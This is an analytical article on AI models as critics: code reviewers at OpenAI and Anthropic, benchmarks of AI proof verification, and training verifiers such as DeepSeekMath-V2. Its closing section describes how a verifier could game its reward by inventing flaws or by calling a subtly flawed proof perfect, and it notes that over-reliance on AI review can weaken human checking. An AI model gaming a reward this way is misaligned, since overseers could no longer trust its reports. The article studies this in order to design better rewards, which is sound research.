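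The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer is about as effective on both, but another of their tests gives some reason to doubt this. They gave the reviewer code with problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and varied how much computation it could use. It consistently found more of these problems in human-written code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as they cut the computation. The reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model, so they may miss the same problems, although the two kinds of code could also differ in difficulty.

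Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) announced a slower and more expensive reviewer. Several agents (models that can use tools and work through a task by themselves) search a pull request for bugs in parallel. They then check one another's findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The reviewer can't approve a pull request, so a person still makes that decision.

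According to Anthropic, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the system. The system reported problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 problems each, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. In one case it flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

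Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This is a weaker claim than 99% precision, because an engineer who thinks a finding is wrong can ignore it without marking it. The figure is also compatible with OpenAI's, since engineers might leave the code unchanged after half of a reviewer's comments but rarely mark one as wrong.

### How often models find what human reviewers found

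Independent researchers have tested AI reviewers on real pull requests, mostly from open-source projects, whose code and review comments are public. They usually hide the human reviewers' comments, have a model review the same change, and count how many of the human reviewers' points it also makes.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests. Given just the diff and a short summary, the models found between 15% and 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when Kumar added more of the surrounding code to the prompt, even on problems that depended on that code. The set-up was very different from OpenAI's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Kumar's prompts contained at most about 2,500 tokens, chosen in advance, while OpenAI's reviewer could search the repository for what it needed and run the code. Context chosen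 in advance may distract a model more than it helps.

Because it is often difficult to decide whether two comments make the same point, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turns 234 human comments into small programs that test whether the code addresses them. It gives each AI reviewer's comments to a separate coding agent, which revises the code, and then runs the tests. Code revised using comments from Anthropic's Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, compared with 24.8% for Devin, 23.1% for PR-Agent and 20.1% for Codex. For 41.5% of the tests, comments from at least one of the four reviewers led to a pass.

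These scores partly reflect how much each reviewer writes. Claude Code averaged 7.3 comments per pull request and Codex 1.8, which fits OpenAI's preference for precision. Both scored 38.1% on the 42 tests that ran the code and checked its behaviour. Claude Code's lead came entirely from the other 192 tests, which inspect the text of the code and can be very strict about how a problem is fixed. In one example, a human reviewer wanted to remove a database field's length limit because long entries wouldn't fit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested a higher limit, so the revised code failed the test.

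Human reviewers score 100% on this benchmark only because of how it was built. The tests came from their comments, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any comment that didn't lead the coding agent to pass. A second group of people reviewing the same changes might well have raised different points too, but nobody tried this. The tests therefore measure how closely models agree with particular reviewers, and a model's score sets no clear limit on how many real problems it can find.

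*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had introduced bugs which users later reported and developers fixed. The best systems, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, found 33.0% and 33.7% of the bugs when they criticized and revised their own reviews before submitting them. They found nearly half of the high-severity bugs, but only about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

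I think a third is more impressive than it sounds. Someone merged each of these pull requests with the bug still in it, so any human reviewers either missed the bug or let it through. The models saw only the diff, and GPT-5.2 is several versions behind OpenAI's latest. But the researchers used a model to exclude bugs that nobody could have detected from the diff, which may have made the test easier. The projects are also well known, so the models could have seen some of the later fixes in training.

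*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found much less overlap between ChatGPT and human reviewers. On 179 pull requests, ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions for better code that the human reviewers had made.

| Test | What the model had to find | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Problems that human reviewers raised | 31% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same, checked by tests on the revised code | 32.1% for one reviewer, 41.5% for four combined |
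| Pereira and colleagues | Bugs that reached the merged code | About 33% |
| *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* | Improvements that human reviewers suggested | 10% |

### False alarms and blind spots

Estimates of how often AI reviewers are wrong vary widely. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), some combinations of tool and model averaged more than seven false alarms per pull request, and several tools had a precision below 10%. Zhang and colleagues examined 92 comments by hand and judged 84% of them useful. In the ChatGPT study, about 40% of the extra problems the model reported were meaningful.

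Better tools may explain some of this, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers count as a false alarm. As Pereira and colleagues point out, *SWR-Bench* counts a comment as a hit only if it matches a change that people had identified. A correct comment about anything else lowers precision. "Useful" is a much looser standard, since a comment can meet it by suggesting a modest improvement.

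Usefulness alone is a misleading measure of a reviewer, because it doesn't account for missed bugs. In Pereira and colleagues' test, 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Usefulness is also hard to judge, even for experts. When three experienced developers labelled 60 of GPT-5.2's comments, agreement between any two of them ranged from 48% to 75%.

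Models and people also tend to notice different things. Zhang and colleagues found that AI reviewers commented more than people on unusual inputs and missing tests, and less on design, documentation and ease of maintenance. They were also worse at finding the points human reviewers raised in those last three categories. On maintenance, the four AI reviewers passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests. They often missed points because they lacked knowledge of the project. For example, one human reviewer asked the author to detect Google's Colab service the same way the rest of the code did, a convention that a newcomer would have struggled to guess from the diff.

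### When the author changes the code

OpenAI's 52.7% is the share of comments that led the author to change something. Companies like this measure because it needs no expert raters and covers every comment they post. It also reflects the judgement of the person who knows the code best. But an author can act on a wrong comment or ignore a correct one.

Suppose a reviewer claims that a function will crash if it receives an empty list. The code's author knows that this can't happen, but adding a one-line check is quicker than arguing. If the author adds it, the comment counts as a success even though it was a false alarm. Authors may also believe a false claim, or pass the comment to a coding agent that makes any requested change. Trębacz and colleagues note that authors often made the changes with Codex's help.

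*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what happens to such comments, covering 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. The researchers counted a proposal of specific replacement code as adopted only if the programmer's new code was more similar to the proposal than to the original code and survived into the merged version, which excludes most coincidental edits. Programmers adopted 56.5% of proposals from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers.

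A gap that wide probably reflects a difference in quality, but its size is unlikely to be an accurate measure of that difference. Many human reviewers can refuse to approve a change until the author deals with their comments, whereas authors can usually ignore an AI reviewer without consequences. More than 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended after their first comment. AI reviewers also proposed replacement code more often, in 57% of their conversations compared with 21% for human reviewers.

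Zhong and colleagues also looked at why authors rejected AI proposals, using a sample of 383 rejected proposals that had received a reply. The proposal was incorrect in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, the author fixed the problem in a different way, which suggests that the reviewer had found a real problem, even if its proposed fix may have been wrong. Other authors said that the change was unnecessary, that they preferred their own style, or that they would deal with it later. So most of the rejected proposals weren't plainly wrong. The 28.7% also isn't a general false-alarm rate for AI reviewers, because the sample excludes proposals that authors adopted and those that nobody answered.

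Not all of the adopted proposals improved the code. Those from AI reviewers added an average of 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for those from humans. The AI proposals also slightly increased the code's complexity, while the human ones slightly reduced it. Adding checks to the code would produce this pattern whether or not the program needed them.

Some public rankings rely on the same signal. Martian's Code Review Bench combines a fixed set of 50 pull requests with data on how developers respond to AI reviewers in practice. CodeRabbit's announcement, *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得* (Nakatsugawa, 2026), reports that its product came first with an F1 of 51.2%. *AI code review benchmarks*, a comparison from its competitor Qodo, cautions that comments developers act on are only a proxy, and that each tool reviews a different mix of projects. Both companies have an interest in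 the ranking, but Qodo's objection is sound, because a tool that reviews careful, responsive teams will look better than an equally good one whose users ignore it.

### Can people stop reading the code?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers. Its most direct evidence is SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. Scores rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But reviewing code is a different task, because SWE-bench gives the model a report that something is wrong, while a reviewer has to find out whether anything is. Kumar makes a similar objection, and the models he tested found less than a third of the problems people had raised.

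Both Zhang and colleagues and Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people for now. This makes sense because people and models notice different problems, so together they should find more than either would alone. The CriticGPT experiment showed such a benefit, but under favourable conditions, since the contractors' job was to write a good critique and they spent a long time on each piece of code. A busy programmer who sees no complaints from the reviewer may just approve the change.

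Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. They also report that fewer merged changes at OpenAI have needed bug fixes afterwards, but they give no figures. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research in which people trusted AI suggestions too much, judged code by how plausible it looked, or became less vigilant. It also notes that studies of AI-written pull requests often contradict one another, even when they use the same data. At the detection rates that Pereira and colleagues measured, even the best reviewers would miss about two-thirds of the known bugs, and a programmer who had stopped reading the code would have no other way to notice them before the merge.

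## Finding errors in proofs written by models

Running a program often exposes its bugs, but a proof in ordinary mathematical prose can't be run, so someone has to read it and check that each step follows from the ones before. Proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof mechanically, but only after someone has translated it into a formal language, which usually takes an expert. Models now write long proofs, and developers want other models to check them.

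Proofs are an unusually strict test of a critic. A step in a proof either follows or doesn't, so a critique of that step is right or wrong, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a summary leaves out something important. A critic also can't rely on the final answer, because a bad argument can reach a correct one, and many problems have no answer to check beyond the statement to be proved. Most of the tests described here use natural errors, which models made while trying to write a correct proof.

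Experts differ over how much detail a proof needs, which limits how strict grading can be. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, all containing planted errors, on a scale from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the expert grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

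### A flawed proof and a correct critique

Here is a short "proof" that 1 is the largest positive whole number:

1. Let *n* be the largest positive whole number.
2. Since *n*² is also a positive whole number, *n*² is at most *n*.
3. Dividing both sides by *n* shows that *n* is at most 1.
4. Therefore *n* = 1.

Steps 2 to 4 follow from step 1. A correct critique points out that step 1 falsely assumes there is a largest positive whole number. The argument shows only that if such a number existed, it would be 1. A critic that objected to the division in step 3 would correctly reject the proof, but for a false reason, because dividing by a positive number is valid.

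Models also make this mistake where it's much harder to see. Kong and colleagues published a model's proof that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The model showed that a shortest curve would have to bend equally everywhere, which only a circle does, and concluded that the circle is the shortest. The expert reviewer called it a fatal error that the model never showed that a shortest curve exists. The reviewer also noted that an earlier step mixes up two sign conventions. This is easy to repair, since the curve bends equally everywhere whichever sign is right.

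The theorem is true, so a verifier that checked only the conclusion would accept the proof. If a verifier stopped at the first error, it would report the sign error and miss the fatal gap.

### Step-by-step checking of olympiad solutions

*HARD2VERIFY* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 29 models find errors in 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. The solutions have 1,860 steps in total and came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the strongest models at the time.

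A team of 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled every step as correct or incorrect. Each solution went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63. The annotators had the official solutions and could use mathematical software, the internet and language models. Their labels therefore serve as an answer key and don't show how well a mathematician would do under the conditions the models faced, which nobody tested.

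A step counted as correct if it contained no miscalculation, followed from earlier correct steps, and applied any theorem properly. A step that relied on an earlier mistake was incorrect even if its own reasoning was sound. For example, if step 1 says that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both are incorrect. Of all the steps, 1,080 (58%) were correct. The rates that Pandit and colleagues report imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout.

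The other 780 steps contain fewer than 780 separate mistakes, because one mistake can make later steps incorrect too. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4 and every later step depends on it, the solution has seven incorrect steps but only one mistake. A verifier that spots the mistake and follows its consequences judges all seven steps correctly, while one that misses it may misjudge all seven.

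| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps flagged | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 97.6% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 97.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 97.6% | 16.5% |

Balanced accuracy, the usual summary of such results, is the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct work and its accuracy on incorrect work. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5% on steps and 89.7% on whole solutions, while Llama 3.3 scored 54.3% and 57.0%. The weak verifiers fail because they accept nearly everything; Llama 3.3 accepted about nine in ten incorrect steps.

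GPT-5 was better at rejecting flawed solutions than at flagging incorrect steps because a single flag is enough to reject a solution, even if it's on the wrong step. When Pandit and colleagues asked directly for the first incorrect step, GPT-5 identified it in 62.7% of the flawed solutions and Llama in 2 of 158. Llama had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, an older test with mostly easier problems, but scored 2.5 here on the same measure. GPT-5 found the first error more reliably when it had to label every step, perhaps because this forced it to inspect each one.

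The errors that weak verifiers accept are often gaps rather than false statements. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal for a single input and then treated them as equal for every input. This is like concluding that *x*² and 2*x* − 1 are always equal because both are 1 when *x* is 1. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. It also accepted a solution in which Claude Sonnet 4 split an argument into cases and left one out.

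Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps that each of the three solution-writing models wrote correctly with the share it correctly judged when checking its own solutions. The second share was higher on nearly every problem, which they take as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a model needs very little skill at checking to get this result. A model that accepts every step gets equal shares, because it correctly judges only the steps it wrote correctly. The second share becomes higher as soon as the model rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones.

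Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch, whichever of the three models did the checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest, both for GPT-5 and for Gemini itself. More recent evidence also suggests that a second model is a better check than repeated self-review. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated judgements were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so unanimity can't do much to separate correct proofs from incorrect ones. A score based on a different model's critiques would rank a correct proof above an incorrect one about 85% to 90% of the time.

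### Scores of newer models

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) has the most recent results on Pandit and colleagues' solutions. Claude Fable 5.1 had a balanced accuracy of 86.0% on whole solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 83.1% and Claude Opus 5 81.0%. These are all below GPT-5's 89.7% from a year earlier, but the two studies used different prompts and settings, and prompts can change a verifier's score a great deal, so the lower scores aren't evidence of decline. The results also give no sign of a dramatic improvement, although only a rerun of GPT-5 under the new conditions could show whether the newer models are better or worse.

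Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' main contribution is a way to label proofs without human annotators. A model writes each step in both prose and Lean, without feedback on whether Lean accepts it. If Lean rejects a step, a second model classifies the error as mathematical or only syntactic. Prose steps before the first mathematical error count as correct, and the step containing the error and all later steps count as incorrect. The errors are natural because they come from attempts to prove the theorem.

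On 200 proofs labelled in this way, each of the four models labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of cases. All four got the same 26 proofs wrong in their original runs. Those proofs might contain especially subtle errors, or the answer key might be wrong. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 examine a sample of steps labelled as errors in the unfiltered data, including 30 from each of the two largest categories of mathematical error. It judged 13 of the 30 to be sound in each category. The researchers think that most of these 13 were correct and that Lean had rejected them for formal reasons. As critics get stronger, their disagreements with an answer key are more likely to result from mistakes in the key.

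### Too strict or too lenient

Kong and colleagues' *AdvancedMathBench*, published in July 2026, uses university mathematics rather than olympiad problems. Its verification test has 888 model-written proofs for problems at undergraduate and doctoral qualifying-exam level. Experts with PhD-level training analysed each proof as a whole and recorded the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it.

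The test is harder than everyday checking. The researchers had Intern-S2-Preview, a model with 35 billion parameters, judge each candidate proof several times, and they kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. A proof also counts as valid only if it has no errors of either kind, so a verifier is wrong to accept a proof even if its only error is a harmless wrong sign.

GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones, making 207 mistakes. Intern rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, making 268. If these counts cover each of the 888 proofs once, GPT-5.5 misjudged about 23% of them and Intern about 30%, a modest difference given how much their mix of errors differed.

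The paper doesn't report how many of the 888 proofs were valid, and no single number is consistent with both models' counts and percentages. The percentages are averages over four attempts, which may explain the mismatch. The table therefore uses the percentages. Its last two columns are calculated for a set in which half the proofs are invalid.

| Verifier | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | Share of rejections that are right | Share of accepted proofs that are invalid |
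|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 21.1% | 26.7% | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 91% | 39% |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 4.8% | 61.3% | 89% | 39% |

Intern is more likely than GPT-5.5 to be right when it rejects a proof, but less likely to be right when it accepts one. A mathematician who plans to read every proof and wants only reliable warnings might therefore prefer Intern, the more lenient verifier. Someone who hopes to skip the accepted proofs would do better with the stricter GPT-5.5, although a quarter of the proofs it accepted from this pile would still be invalid.

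Strong models can be lenient too. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second in the study at writing undergraduate proofs, but it accepted about as many invalid proofs as Intern did.

Of GPT-5.5's 95 wrongful rejections, 94 were due to excessive strictness. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or unimportant choices of notation as real errors. In one example of this mistake, a verifier rejects a valid argument about stability because it uses a standard approximation without writing out the routine derivation. GPT-5.5 was particularly strict on a set of 91 doctoral-level proofs, accepting only 53% of the valid ones.

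Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 51 had an important claim without adequate justification, the most common flaw. Another 11 had a wrong reference to an earlier part of the same proof, such as citing step 4 for a result from steps 2 and 3. A human reader might reasonably let that pass, so not all of the 112 are serious failures.

### Avoiding an error and spotting it

Kong and colleagues argue that models can avoid certain errors when writing proofs but miss them when checking proofs. GPT-5.5 failed to produce a valid proof in 94 cases, of which 26 involved faulty reasoning and 2 had structural problems such as a missing case. When checking proofs, it missed 74 flaws in reasoning and 25 structural ones.

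These counts don't establish the claim, because they come from different collections of proofs. Several models wrote the proofs in the verification test, and some are much weaker at writing proofs than GPT-5.5, so the test may contain many more structural flaws than GPT-5.5's own work. Kong and colleagues don't report how many flaws of each type the test contains, so the 25 that GPT-5.5 missed could be most of the flaws of that type or a small fraction of them.

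Their other, more informative analysis compared how well 11 models wrote proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems with how well they judged other proofs of the same problems. The models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more of the invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical), but they also tended to accept fewer of the valid ones. As a result, skill at writing proofs was only weakly related to the overall verification score. Pandit and colleagues saw a similar pattern: the models that accepted nearly every step were also roughly the worst at solving difficult problems. Mathematical ability seems to help models find errors, but not to judge which objections matter.

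### Model graders and expert graders

Teachers also have to decide how much detail to demand. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared model graders with experts on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Grades ran from 0 to 1, and the pass mark was 0.9, so a proof could pass despite small faults in its presentation.

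The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest, passing 72.2%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with 74.1%. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. The differences were larger than these totals suggest, because wrongful passes and wrongful fails partly cancel out. The reported rates work out as follows for 1,000 proofs:

| Grader | Proofs passed | Passed, but experts failed them | Failed, but experts passed them | Total disagreements |
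|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 722 | 128 | 83 | 211 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 741 | 123 | 59 | 182 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 902 | 242 | 17 | 259 |

GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore the better grader despite its higher pass rate. It still passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, compared with 39.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 74.8% for Llama.

Whether the models graded higher or lower than the experts depended on the subject. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, Llama's grades averaged 0.36 higher than the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded about 0.15 lower than the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models give high grades to combinatorial arguments that look rigorous and penalize steps in complex analysis that experts consider routine.

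Differences in proof quality may be a simpler explanation for part of this. Models wrote poor proofs in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the time, and very good ones in complex analysis. Mistakes in grading a proof that deserves a very low grade will mostly be too generous, and mistakes in grading one that deserves full marks can only be too harsh. A grader that made random mistakes would therefore look lenient in combinatorics and strict in complex analysis.

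Appearance seems to have had a small effect on grades. Llama and Qwen gave somewhat higher grades to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were below 0.2, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. Graders hardly favoured proofs by models from their own company once the researchers accounted for quality.

The cheaper verifiers that researchers use to filter proofs are also often lenient. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 disagreements between its verifier and GPT-5.4. The verifier was wrong in 13 of them, and in 10 of those it had accepted a solution that left out an important step.

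### What better prompts can do for small models

A model's strictness also depends on its instructions. GPT-5.2 rejected a third of the valid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro, a more powerful version, rejected only about 9% of the proofs that Gonzalez and colleagues' experts had passed. The difference could come from the model, the proofs, the pass mark or the prompt. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, 2026) isolated the effect of the prompt by giving the same proofs to the same models with three sets of instructions. Instructions to evaluate proofs strictly, step by step, made models reject many more valid proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

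Naik and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on three collections of olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Averaged over the prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less consistent. When asked for each verdict three times, they gave the same answer all three times up to 25 percentage points less often than the larger models.

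Almost all of the accuracy gap between the small and large models came from the small models' leniency. They accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the large ones on average, but rejected valid proofs only 1.1 points more often. The models typically failed either by repeating the flawed reasoning and agreeing with it, or by filling a gap with their own argument and then judging the proof as if its author had written that argument.

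The researchers made use of the second habit. One of their prompts tells the model to try to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needs a real repair. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for more such prompts, and it produced a set of 12. With at least one of these prompts, gpt-oss-120b correctly identified the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. No single prompt came close to that total, and the most sceptical one, which tells the model to assume that the proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, caught 108.

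Some of these error-catching prompts led the model to reject more than a third of valid proofs, so Naik and colleagues built a second set for everyday use. It has one general prompt that runs five times and seven specialized prompts that run once each, and a proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 answers are favourable. On one collection of proofs, this set raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. With these prompts, the model was more accurate there than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

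The gains are more convincing because they carried over to models and collections that the researchers hadn't used to develop the prompts. But the small models gave 12 answers per verdict while the large ones gave one, and the researchers didn't report giving the large models the same help. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can match one attempt by a large model, which is useful to anyone on a budget, but not that the two are equally capable.

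### Why some votes help and others don't

Pandit and colleagues combined up to 16 quick answers from gpt-oss-20b by majority vote and found the result hardly better than a single answer. Letting the model reason for longer worked much better. Repetition did help Kong and colleagues, who improved a verifier by running it eight times and accepting a proof only if all eight answers were favourable.

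The voting rule explains much of the difference. Suppose a verifier has a 40% chance of catching a particular flaw each time it reads a proof. If nine readings were independent, a majority would catch the flaw only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single reading. A rule that rejects the proof after any single objection would catch the flaw 99% of the time, but it would also reject 37% of valid proofs if each reading had a 5% chance of rejecting one.

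In practice, repeated readings are far from independent. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, the unanimity rule raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. Both changes would have been much larger if the readings were independent, so many of the same mistakes must have recurred across the eight readings. Naik and colleagues' varied prompts probably help because they make the model look for different things each time.

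### From a correct verdict to a correct critique

Most of these results concern verdicts, which on flawed proofs give only an upper limit for the share of correct critiques. The studies differ in how much more they check:

| Study | Verdict | Location of the error | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
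| Gonzalez and colleagues | Yes, as a grade | No | No |
| Naik and colleagues | Yes | No | Only while developing the prompts |

The model that grades critiques for Kong and colleagues gives partial credit. For the proof about the circle, a critique earns full credit if it identifies both the fatal gap and the sign slip, and 0.75 if it finds only the fatal gap. It earns 0.5 if it rejects the proof solely because of the sign slip, or for some mistaken reason, and nothing if it accepts the proof.

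Under this scoring, GPT-5.5's 55.1% on invalid proofs is its average credit, not the share of proofs for which it gave a correct reason. Divided among the 73.3% of invalid proofs that it rejected, that is 0.75 per proof. GPT-5.5 could have earned this by finding the main error every time but missing minor ones, or by giving perfect critiques half the time and poor ones the other half. It could therefore have given poor reasons for anywhere from almost none to about half of its correct rejections, so the earlier estimate of a quarter is too precise.

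Claude Opus 4.8 earned an average of 0.92 per correct rejection, the highest of the 11 models. It objected to few invalid proofs, but when it did, its reasons usually agreed with the experts'. It may have caught only the most obvious errors, which are also the easiest to explain. Claude came last on the overall verdict score, so a ranking by verdicts alone would not show how good its reasons were.

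Naik and colleagues made a more direct estimate by checking the reasons models gave. When they gave their 12 error-finding prompts to two other small models, about 85% of the errors those models reported in flawed proofs matched the error recorded for the proof. But GPT-5 Mini had written those records with the help of correct proofs and grading guidelines, and the researchers inspected only 15 of the 140. Some of the remaining 15% of reported errors may have correctly identified a different flaw in the same proof.

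Checking a verifier's reasons may be useful in training as well as in measurement. Kong and colleagues trained two verifiers, rewarding one only for correct verdicts and the other for its reasons as well. The first rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, while the second rejected 72.1% and was no less accurate on valid ones. The comparison used only 94 proofs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

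## Training a model to critique: DeepSeekMath-V2 and related methods

The simplest way to train a critic is to reward it when its verdict is right. *SWE-Critix* (2026) does this for critics of coding agents. The critic reads a record of an agent's actions and gives a yes-or-no verdict. Its reward is +1 if the verdict agrees with the results of the software's tests and −1 if it doesn't, so nobody has to grade the critiques.

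A reward like this is the same for every critique that reaches the right verdict, whatever reason it gives. For the "proof" that 1 is the largest positive whole number, a critic would get the same reward for objecting to the valid division as for spotting the false assumption. Training then makes both critiques more likely.

Models sometimes reach correct verdicts without checking the answer themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) classified the reasoning behind models' verdicts. When OpenAI's gpt-oss could read opening arguments from both the model proposing an answer and the model criticizing it, it tended to rely on those arguments instead of working through the problem, even when its verdict was right.

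Rewarding a critic only for its verdicts still improves it slightly. Before training, the verifier in Kong and colleagues' experiment rejected 51.6% of invalid proofs and accepted 76.1% of valid ones. After training on verdict rewards alone, it rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and accepted 65.5% of valid ones, so much of what it learned was to be stricter. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, rose only from 63.9% to 66.4%. Rewarding its reasons as well worked somewhat better.

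Kong and colleagues rewarded critiques for their reasons by comparing each one with an expert's analysis of the same proof, so an expert has to analyse every proof used in training. DeepSeek tried to train a model that could check a critique without such an analysis.

### DeepSeek's verifier and the model that checks it

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model that writes mathematical proofs and critiques them. They started with 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website about competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, revising them over several rounds because its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs:

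- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists any flaws and predicts the score. Its initial reward was:

*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub>, where *R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

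Here *s* is the experts' score and *s*′ is the verifier's prediction. *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 therefore gets a reward of 0.5.

Nothing in this formula depends on the flaws that the verifier lists. Shao and colleagues point out that it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while inventing every flaw. They therefore had experts grade the verifier's critiques and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether each reported flaw exists and whether the critique explains it accurately. It gives a critique 0 if none of the reported flaws holds up and 0.5 if only some do. A critique whose flaws all hold up gets 1, unless it is badly worded or its score doesn't fit the flaws. This grade multiplies the verifier's reward:

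*R*<sub>V</sub> = *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score can't make up for an invented flaw. The table applies both formulas to a proof that the experts scored 0.5:

| Verifier's critique | Reward without the meta-verifier | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.5, with a real flaw | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0.5, with one real flaw and one invented flaw | 1 | 0.5 |
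| Score 0.5, with only an invented flaw | 1 | 0 |
| Score 1, with no flaws reported | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a limit of the method. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept any critique that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious ones. It can therefore catch invented flaws but not missed ones, which only the score term penalizes. When a proof seems to have a minor error that the verifier can't find, the verifier gets more reward by calling the proof perfect than by guessing at the error. This doesn't work for a fatally flawed proof, because giving it a score of 1 earns no reward.

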